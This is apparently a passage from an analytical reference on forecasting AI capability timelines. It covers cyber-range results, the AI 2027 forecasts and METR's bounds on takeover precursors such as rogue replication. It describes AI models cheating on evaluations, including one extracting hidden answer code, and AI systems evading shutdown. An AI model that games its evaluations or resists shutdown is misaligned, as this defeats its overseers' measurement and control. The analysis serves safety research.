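| 4.1 to 5.0 months | The same estimate with any one model left out | 14 to 17 months | 2.1 to 2.6 months |

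Progress may already be faster than both of AISI's estimates. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above both trends, though AISI was unsure whether this was a new pace or a one-time jump. For models released over the past year, AISI also found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. By our calculation, applying that increase to the 4.7-month estimate would give a doubling time of 2.9 months and a spread of only ten months, although the 60% and 4.7-month figures cover different sets of models.

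These doubling times also depend on hour estimates. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few people have been timed on any of them. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the small budget. The Last Ones is longer than every task in the collection, so AISI can't use its own measurements to confirm where a 20-hour attack belongs on the trend.

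### A harder network

The Last Ones soon became too easy to separate the best models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by the summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on it, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. AISI built harder simulations and published results for the hardest on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both of these OpenAI models completed the attack in every run they finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Success on this network jumped from no runs to every completed run, whereas on The Last Ones it had risen in stages, from none of ten attempts to three and then six.

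According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, and its chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". If that means a year longer, the forecast was off by three doublings at four months each. The missed date alone doesn't show whether AISI overestimated the required hours by a factor of eight (our calculation) or judged the hours well and underestimated the pace of AI progress.

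News coverage of the test gives several durations that a reader could mistake for task hours. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours and its median run took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours. These figures are the designers' time and the models' running time, and none of them measures how long an expert attacker would need.

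The time a person would need for Zero Energy would be harder to estimate than for The Last Ones, because AISI planted no route into the network. An estimator has no fixed list of steps to add up and must also guess how long a person would take to find a way in. A configuration mistake then gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so an estimate made for the original design would have been too high. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had automated protection, but it still had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

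### What a range would have looked like

AISI gives its estimate for The Last Ones as a single figure, and the revision from 14 hours to 20 shows the uncertainty better than the wording does. AISI doesn't convert the figure into a date, and it describes its exponential curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so any forecast based on these hours is not AISI's own.

The Decoder kept the hedge, writing that AISI "estimates" the attack would take an expert "about 20 hours". Bowley also introduced the 14 hours as an estimate, but by the end of his cost comparison he wrote that the expert finishes in "14 hours, once, reliably", although nobody had shown this.

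The finance tasks suggested that the estimated hours for a well-specified job of a few days should span a factor of about three. A range of that width centred on AISI's later figure would be 12 to 33 hours. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6 and assuming four months per doubling, we calculate that the forecast would have run from February to August 2026. The first successful attacks fell well inside that period.

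## The "superhuman coder" of AI 2027 and later revisions

AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI systems become superhuman programmers in early 2027, speed up AI research and go on to surpass people at almost all intellectual work. An accompanying forecast of when AI will take over the programming at AI companies uses a range of hours whose top is 15,000 times its bottom, which is far wider than the range for a simulated attack like The Last Ones.

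*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The definition covers writing the code for experiments but not choosing which experiments to run.

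The rest of the story depends on this milestone, because superhuman coders would speed up the research that produces their successors. Lifland's median estimate is that these coders would make AI algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic's is 5.5 times, with an interval of 2 to 20.

### Two estimates of the required hours

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend at an 80% success rate. It starts in March 2025 from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each author estimated how long the horizon on METR's tasks would have to be for a superhuman coder, and gave an 80% interval with a lognormal distribution. All the figures are in working time:

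| | Low end | Median | High end | High end divided by low end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 1 month (160 hours) | 10 years (20,000 hours) | 1,200 years (2.4 million hours) | 15,000 |
| Jurkovic | 16 hours | 1.5 months (about 250 hours) | 2 years (4,000 hours) | 250 |

Jurkovic reasoned that METR's human testers have a horizon of only about 90 minutes by the same measure, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once it reaches 90 minutes. He expected a one-month horizon to be enough to automate large parts of AI research with a little help from colleagues. He called ten years a sensible upper bound.

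Jurkovic and Lifland looked at the same tasks and measurements but disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is ten years, which is Jurkovic's upper bound. By our calculation, Jurkovic's distribution gives about a 2% chance that the required horizon is longer than that, while Lifland's gives 50%.

### From real projects to METR's tasks

Lifland first considered real coding tasks, timed on the best people with strong incentives to finish quickly. He estimated that a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take these people six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He thought an AI system able to do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and that anything under a week was very unlikely to be enough.

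He then converted this into a horizon on METR's tasks, which raised the low end fourfold, the median about 20-fold and the high end 100-fold. His main reason was that METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real projects, especially the lack of quick feedback on whether the work is going well. In addition, METR's testers are competent newcomers, who take longer than the best engineers working on code they know, so the same job counts for more hours on METR's scale. METR also grades some tasks more harshly than an employer would, which was a reason for a smaller increase.

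The range on real work is 600-fold, but most of the width of the final range comes from converting between real work and METR's tasks. If the two sources of error are independent, we calculate that the conversion factor has an 80% interval from roughly one half to more than 700, a range of about 1,300-fold, and contributes 56% of the variance. Lifland conceded that 1,200 years sounds high but thought the gaps between METR's tasks and real work might be very large.

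Expressing a lack of feedback as extra hours is odd, and the authors' other method avoids it. That method first forecasts when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then requires an 80% horizon of only 8 to 1,000 hours on well-specified coding projects. Both authors gave this 125-fold interval, even though their requirements in the simpler method were far apart.

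Lifland treated the remaining difficulties as separate delays, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. He estimated six months for working without feedback, with an interval of 0.8 to 45, and 6.9 months for reaching the required cost and speed, with an interval of 1 to 48. He trusted this method more because it makes the gaps explicit. Uncertainty in the delays also carries over directly to the forecast date, whereas converting the difficulties to hours shrinks their uncertainty through a logarithm.

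### The ranges at a constant doubling time

Lifland and Jurkovic both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months. If that stays constant, Lifland's 15,000-fold range is 13.9 doublings and spreads the date over 5.2 years. Jurkovic's 250-fold range spreads it over three years. Their medians differ 79-fold, which puts the dates 28 months apart, at December 2028 for Jurkovic and April 2031 for Lifland (our calculation).

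Even with ranges this wide, the required hours contribute less uncertainty to the forecast dates than the trend does. The authors' 80% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.5 to 9 months. When we put their inputs into the variance formula from the start of this reference, the required hours account for only about a quarter of the variance in either author's date, because both requirements are so many doublings away.

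AI 2027's program draws one value for the task hours, works out a date, and repeats this many times. This avoids the mistake of averaging the hours before converting them to a date. The arithmetic mean of Lifland's distribution is about 11,000 work-years, and using it would have delayed his date by almost four years (our calculation).

### When each doubling is faster than the last

The published medians of this method are much closer together than 28 months, since both fall in 2027. A main reason is that the authors gave a large chance to growth faster than exponential, 45% in Lifland's case and 40% in Jurkovic's. In those runs each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, and the total time for *n* doublings is

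$$T = 4.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 45\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n}) \text{ months}$$

The total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes. With a March 2025 start, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028, so no estimate of the required hours can push the date past then. Lifland's median requirement of 20,000 hours is 16.3 doublings away and takes 37 months to reach. Jurkovic's is ten doublings away and takes 29 months. The gap between them shrinks from 28 months to about eight.

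Both authors also gave a 10% chance to growth slower than exponential, with each doubling taking 10% longer than the last. The time is then 45 × (1.1^*n* − 1) months, which has no ceiling. Our calculation compares the three assumptions:

| Difference in the date | Constant 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two medians | 28 months | 8 months | 8 years |
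| Across Jurkovic's 250-fold interval | 3 years | 14 months | 7.5 years |
| Across Lifland's 15,000-fold interval | 5.2 years | 13 months | 25 years |

Lifland's interval for task hours is 60 times as wide as Jurkovic's, but with accelerating growth it gives a slightly narrower range of dates. This is because Lifland's requirements are longer, and by the time the trend reaches them, doublings come so quickly that extra hours add little time. Beyond his median, another factor of ten in the hours adds less than two and a half months, compared with 15 months if the doubling time is constant.

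The required hours therefore matter a great deal to a forecast that assumes a slowdown but can make almost no difference to one that assumes acceleration. Combining the two assumptions produces a lopsided forecast, with most of the probability within a few years and the rest spread over decades.

These figures leave out three steps in the authors' model. The authors add about four months for making the AI system cheap and fast enough, and subtract about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. They also assume that AI speeds up research before the milestone. We calculate that AI would be advancing 4.75 times as fast by the time superhuman coders arrive, using Lifland's median for those coders and assuming that algorithms account for half of all progress.

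The research speed-up has the largest effect. With every input at Lifland's median, the full model gives January 2027 for accelerating growth and September 2028 for a constant trend. Our simplified versions give April 2028 and April 2031, so the omitted steps make the dates 15 and 31 months earlier. They also bring the two dates closer together, much as acceleration does.

### Is acceleration plausible?

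Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that METR's trend had been faster since 2024 than over the full period since 2019. They also thought that people need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Another argument is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. If a horizon is the task length beyond which it is better to hire a person, it must then become infinite, which cannot happen on an ordinary exponential trend.

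The last argument doesn't fit METR's definition, a point acknowledged in a footnote. METR measures how often a model succeeds, not whether it beats a person. A system could be better than everyone at thousand-year projects and still fail at most of them, so its horizon would be finite. The recent speed-up may also come from companies' heavier training of AI agents since 2024, which can't keep growing at the same rate once it uses most of their computing power.

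In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model. One objection was that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on almost the same date wherever it starts. A reader had tested this by changing the starting horizon in the program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. The shorter starting horizon adds about 36 doublings, which would take about 13 years at a constant doubling time (our calculation).

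Lifland replies that one shouldn't change the starting horizon alone, because acceleration is more plausible at long horizons than at short ones. That defends the model against the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure, which the April version applied in every accelerating run without any uncertainty. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's data, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

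titotal also doubted that long tasks are easier for AI to learn, since there are far more tutorials and worked examples for a day's programming than for a year's. We find this part of the critique the most persuasive. Existing data can't distinguish the curves, so the choice between them rests on arguments about tasks that no AI system has yet attempted, and that choice determines whether the required hours matter.

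*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes "a few outright errors" but disputes most of the criticism. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, found moved Lifland's median for the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The authors still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

### The published dates and the title

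Lifland and Jurkovic reported medians and 80% intervals for each method and for their overall views, which allow for politics, the economy and other things outside the models:

| Forecast for a superhuman coder | April 2025 | May 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic, extending METR's trend | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Jurkovic, overall view | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | none |
| Lifland, extending METR's trend | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | February 2029 (April 2026 to 2052) |
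| Lifland, RE-Bench and separate delays | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | March 2030 (February 2026 to 2095) |
| Lifland, overall view | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | none |

The May revision delayed Lifland's median for the simpler method by 18 months without changing the required hours. About 13 months of the delay came from accounting for how each software improvement takes more research than the last. Another five months came from making acceleration less likely at short horizons and more likely at long ones.

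This forecast does better on the first two of our three questions than the others covered so far. It gives the hours as a range, with a probability and reasons, and carries that range into the date. But the title, which most people know, contains a single year that is earlier than either author's overall median, by three years in Lifland's case.

The year 2027 was originally one author's median for AGI, but the authors' estimates moved later before they published the scenario. One of them wrote in the discussion of *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that by then it was too late to rewrite the story to happen a year later. The same author added that a footnote on the scenario's front page gives their medians as somewhat later and explains that the story shows "something like our mode", meaning the single most likely time. Lifland was less definite in AXRP's *Eli Lifland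 on AI 2027* (August 2026), where he said "we could debate" whether the date meant the median or the mode.

The mode is a reasonable choice for a story, which has to happen at a particular time. But when a forecast has a long late tail, the mode falls earlier than the median. In Lifland's original run of the simpler method, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027. After the revision, they were 2027 and February 2029. Stretching the late tail would delay the median further but hardly move the mode, so a title that gives the mode can't show how uncertain the authors are about task hours.

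This caused confusion when the group published a new model at the end of 2025. The Guardian, The Washington Post and other newspapers reported a delay by comparing the old mode with the new median, so part of the reported delay was the difference between the old forecast's mode and its median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the comparison wrong but admits that the group hadn't reported its old medians "very prominently".

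### From required hours to required computing

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, presents a new model in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI system that can replace a company's entire programming staff. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder because the system doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap.

The model now converts the required hours into a date indirectly, through "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. It uses METR's trend to estimate how horizons grow with effective compute, then extends that relationship to find how much effective compute is needed for the horizon to reach the required length. Finally, it simulates how fast companies will reach that level, given their chips, staff and help from AI.

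Rough figures from Thomas Kwa, the lead researcher on METR's time-horizon paper, imply that an eightfold longer horizon takes about 45 times as much effective compute. Raising the required hours tenfold would then raise the required compute about 68-fold. That increase would take 13 months if effective compute grows 45-fold a year, but 22 months if growth slows to tenfold a year (our calculation). The authors expect investment and hiring to slow, so a large requirement can delay the date by much more than METR's current trend implies.

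The program runs the simulation repeatedly with random values for its uncertain inputs, so it produces a distribution of dates, like the older one. With median inputs, it gives December 2031 for a superhuman coder, about five years later than the old model did with accelerating growth. About two of those years come from a lower estimate of how much AI will help before the milestone.

Lifland then adjusted the results for errors the group might have missed and for possible shortages of training data. His overall distribution had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. Uncertainty about task hours can't produce a range of nearly 60 years unless progress also slows down.

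The required horizon was still a guess. Lifland's median had risen to about 125 years, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario, used three years. Kokotajlo asked whether one month might be enough or whether it would take 100 years, a range of about 1,250-fold. Covering that range would take almost three and a half years at four months per doubling (our calculation). He also reported that switching from accelerating to exponential growth, with his other inputs unchanged, moved his date from 2029 to 2034. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

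In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Cutting the hours to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. We calculate that the faster doubling time brings the date forward by a further 16 to 18 months, if we apply a constant trend to Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The same model contributed to both changes, since its measured horizon supported the faster trend and its usefulness lowered the requirement. That may be sensible, but the variance formula assumes that errors in the two inputs are independent, and here they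 aren't. If Claude Opus 4.6 is less capable than it appeared, both changes went too far.

### Measuring productivity instead

Kwa objected to relying on time horizons at all. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he pointed out that one input to the new model could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. This input, the successor to the 10% rule, determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Kwa thought that time horizons of several years were too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the input well.

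The late date comes from assuming that each doubling is as hard as the last. Kokotajlo got 2034 with the same assumption, and much of the 15-year difference probably comes from the task-length requirement, since Kwa was discussing Lifland's requirement of 125 years. Disagreement about the required hours matters more when growth doesn't accelerate and companies run short of money and chips.

Kwa proposed using "uplift", the amount by which AI increases the output of the people who work with it. His own model has eight inputs instead of 33 and no time horizon. If AI automates a fraction *f* of research tasks and people remain the bottleneck on the rest, output rises by a factor of

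$$\text{uplift} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

Kwa guessed that *f*, the fraction automated, was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.3 to 2. The fraction then follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. The median date for 99% automation is 2032.

This removes the required hours from the forecast but leaves a similar uncertainty about how steep the curve is. Over Kwa's range of values, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. At the growth rate he assumed for January 2026, and without further speed-up of research, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years (our calculation). The difference of almost five years is much smaller than the 21 years between 2028 and 2049.

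Lifland doubted that uplift would give much narrower intervals, because there was little evidence of its current level or trend. He also thought Kwa's model assigned an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040. Kwa agreed that he was less certain overall than his model implied. Both thought uplift might become the better basis for forecasts by the end of 2026, when more measurements would exist.

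An example from their exchange supports Lifland's caution. Kwa took an uplift of 1.6 for the start of 2026, which means that AI automated 37.5% of tasks, and assumed that it had automated at most 20% a year earlier. He extended that growth and calculated that AI would automate 95% of research when the horizon reached 14 years, well below Lifland's 125. But the 1.6 was out of date, and the new model's median was 1.8. With that figure, the same calculation gives a horizon of about one year, less than a tenth as long, and a date 15 months earlier (our calculation).

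By August the group had moved toward Kwa's position. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, adds a version of the model that uses coding uplift. It describes the uplift needed for an automated coder as "much less uncertain" than the horizon. The authors still expect some acceleration, but it matters far less in this version. Each author now assigns his own weights to three definitions of the milestone, so the required hours affect only part of the forecast.

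## METR's upper bound for rogue replication and automated AI research

Lifland and Kokotajlo needed an estimate of the required hours because they were forecasting when a milestone would arrive. Showing that it won't arrive soon requires only a lower bound on those hours. If AI systems can't plausibly exceed a 20-hour horizon by a certain date, and the milestone surely requires more than that, it makes no difference whether it requires 400 hours or 400,000. METR argued this way in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. It concluded that OpenAI's models posed a very low risk of an AI takeover over the next six months, provided that progress stayed on trend.

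### Two precursors of a takeover

METR considered two developments that would make a takeover much more plausible. One is automated AI research, in which AI systems speed up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with working without AI, or otherwise set off a rapid intelligence explosion. The other is rogue replication, in which AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut them down.

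Rogue replication or automated AI research could happen inside a company before it releases a model. METR therefore needed an upper bound on the capabilities of both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and any models OpenAI might develop over the following six months. Its assessment left out some other routes to a takeover, such as AI agents sabotaging the company that runs them.

### How METR calculated the bound

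METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. To project the horizon forward, METR drew many random samples from its data, as Kwa and colleagues had done for their one-month forecast. For each sample, it calculated the model's current horizon and how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past few years.

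METR estimated the newest model's time horizon and the past growth rate together because both depend on the same tasks. A sample with many tasks that suit the newest model raises that model's estimated horizon and can also make past growth look faster. Separate estimates would miss this combination, which produces the highest projections.

METR then extended the trend in each sample, starting 60 days early in case OpenAI had been using an equally capable model internally before the release. At four months per doubling, the early start raises every projected horizon by about 40% (our calculation). Finally, for each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile, the horizon that only one sample in 40 exceeds.

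For April 2026 this gave 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. By our calculation, a single trend line from that measurement, with the same 60-day head start, would have reached eight to ten hours that month if the horizon doubled every four months, and five to six hours if it doubled every seven. METR believed most other ways of extrapolating would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound. It wrote that confidential information from OpenAI, which readers can't check, supported this figure.

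The one-in-40 chance applies only if the trend holds. METR could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, and it had been making such projections for only eight months. It also relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's capabilities and that METR had received any techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance.

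### Why 20 hours seemed too short

To illustrate the bound, METR listed tasks that it thought would take an expert more than 20 hours and that it expected AI systems to fail more often than not. They included rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it and writing a program that tells users when and where to stargaze. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version on the stargazing task and a text-based adventure game. The models failed all five attempts at each task.

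These are ordinary software projects, and METR argued that real conditions are harder. It had seen agents solve hour-long programming problems but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a trial with early-2025 tools, experienced developers gained little or no productivity from AI, even on short tasks, although models at the time had horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treated its benchmark results as a rough upper limit on what the models could do outside the benchmark.

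METR also argued that the need for human supervision limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a programmer needs 10% as long to review, correct and understand an AI system's code as to write it themselves. Even if the AI works instantly, the programmer finishes at most ten times as fast. METR thought that checking takes more than 10% of the writing time in at least some areas, so a speed-up above tenfold would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight.

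To replicate and survive on its own, a rogue AI system would have to avoid fraud investigators and the police while running complex operations, which METR thought would require much greater reliability. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. By our calculation from METR's fitted curve, a model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have a 98% horizon of only about 25 minutes, though the curve is unreliable at such high success rates.

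The argument from messy conditions is sound, but it justifies only a limited delay in the forecast dates. If real-world horizons are a tenth as long as benchmark horizons and both double every four months, real-world horizons lag by 13 months (our calculation). The lag shrinks if developers improve their models' reliability faster than they lengthen the horizon.

### The missing requirement

METR judged 20 hours to be "below what we consider necessary" for either precursor, but its report gives no number or range for the hours that would be enough. Readers therefore can't tell how large the safety margin is or how long the conclusion would remain valid.

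Our calculation starts from the 20-hour bound and shows how long AI systems would take to reach three possible requirements:

| Required hours | Doublings from 20 hours | At 4 months per doubling | At 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.0 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 400 | 4.3 | 17 months | 28 months |
| 4,000 | 7.6 | 31 months | 49 months |

All three requirements are compatible with METR's conclusion about April 2026. But on the faster trend, the same conclusion would hold until August 2026 with the lowest requirement and until autumn 2028 with the highest.

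Other published estimates suggest that the margin could have been small. Kwa and colleagues, writing for METR earlier in 2025, expected substantial automation of AI research at horizons of tens of hours. If that meant 30 hours, and horizons doubled every four months, the margin was a little over two months. The low end of Jurkovic's range for a superhuman coder was 16 hours at 80% success. METR's bound corresponds to about five hours at that success rate, which leaves a margin of less than seven months (our calculation). A tenfold speed-up probably requires more than either milestone.

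With a stated requirement, readers could also have seen which of METR's robustness checks mattered. Some of the model's failures came from faulty tasks, and METR had marked 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated. When METR removed seven faulty tasks and counted the cheating as success, the measured horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, which it described as "far from concerning". If the April projection rose in proportion, it would be about 26 hours (our calculation), above the 20-hour bound. This variant is deliberately generous to the model, since METR had good reasons to disqualify the cheating. But a 26-hour horizon would be worrying if the requirement is 25 hours, and harmless if it is 400.

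The report therefore does unevenly on our three questions. It implies a lower bound on the required hours but gives no estimate. METR's conclusion carefully accounts for uncertainty about the horizon and the growth rate, but not about the required hours. In the summary, METR writes that further development "would pose low risk" over six months if trends hold, and immediately warns that they might not. Quoting that passage in full would preserve the time limit and the condition, but would not show that the conclusion also depends on a number of required hours that METR never specified.

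### When a bound stops settling the question

A bound like this is most useful when the horizon is far below every plausible requirement. The forecaster can then ignore the upper end of the range of required hours, which is usually the hardest part to estimate. Lifland's 2.4 million hours and Jurkovic's 4,000 hours are both far above 20 hours, even though they give very different arrival dates.

As horizons grow, the lower end of the range becomes decisive. Suppose a forecaster gives the required hours an 80% chance of lying between 40 and 4,000, with a lognormal distribution. If the upper bound on the horizon starts at 20 hours in April 2026 and doubles every four months, we can calculate the probability that the requirement lies below it:

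| Date | Upper bound on the horizon | Probability that the requirement is lower |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 20 hours | 5% |
| August 2026 | 40 hours | 10% |
| December 2026 | 80 hours | 19% |
| April 2027 | 160 hours | 31% |
| August 2027 | 320 hours | 45% |

The forecaster can reasonably call the scenario very unlikely in the first row but not in the last, although the estimated requirement is the same in both. At a probability of 45%, the forecaster can no longer dismiss the scenario by pointing to short horizons, and has to estimate the required hours or find other evidence. A catastrophe is less likely than that, because real horizons will usually be below the bound and an AI system able to do harm may not do it.

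### What the models of early 2026 could do

OpenAI's released models stayed well below the bound. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a 50% horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes. GPT-5.4, which METR added to its tracker on April 10, 2026, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 42 minutes. METR had no measurement for the next model, GPT-5.5, and these results don't cover what OpenAI was running internally.

The comparison also spans two task suites, because METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has an estimated time horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes. Scaling the projection of 13 hours 25 minutes by the ratio of that model's new horizon to its old one gives almost 20 hours (our calculation), about three times the horizon of GPT-5.2.

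Anthropic's models came closer to the 20-hour bound than OpenAI's did. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, had one of at least 16. These results don't refute METR's bound, which was based on the growth of OpenAI's models and covered only agents that OpenAI developed. But the danger from rogue replication doesn't depend on which company trained the model. A reader who applied the 20-hour limit to the whole industry would have found Claude Mythos Preview either close to the limit or past it by April, and METR's suite couldn't establish which.

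### How METR argued later

By then, assessments relied more on evidence from experience. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%.

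This was another one-sided bound, and a very loose one. METR pointed out that an employee who chose that answer might have meant any probability from zero to 50%. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this largely on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model was automating any dangerous field of research. It also warned that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, for example if AI systems ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

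OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then made the time horizon itself hard to use. METR (2026) found in June that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR treated such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
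| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, or 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months (our calculation). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the horizon by a factor of only 1.4. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

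METR could not have repeated its November argument with these numbers. Even when it counted cheating as failure, the top of the interval was 40 hours, twice the old bound, without allowing for six more months of progress. METR instead relied on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and on the long-term trend. From these it inferred that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, and so would not enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Its summary gives no figure for the hours required and no separate verdict on rogue replication.

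A new model can be compared with its predecessors without knowing the required hours, because people have already seen what the predecessors do. But small increases can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. If each of four successive models has a horizon 50% longer than the last, the fourth has about five times the horizon of the model before the first (our calculation).

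By November 2026, METR was studying the speed-up directly. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they attributed most of the roughly twofold speed-up in development there to help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this conclusion, just as they can't check the confidential basis for the 20-hour bound. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the findings, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

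A threshold expressed as a speed-up is also ambiguous. METR's 2025 definition refers to a tenfold speed-up of researchers, not of overall progress. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken literally, that exceeds METR's threshold. But the estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and METR had written in May that it doubted people could judge AI's effect on their own work accurately. Even if the figure were correct, progress would not be 12 times as fast, because research also needs computing power. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was about twice as fast as it would be without AI.
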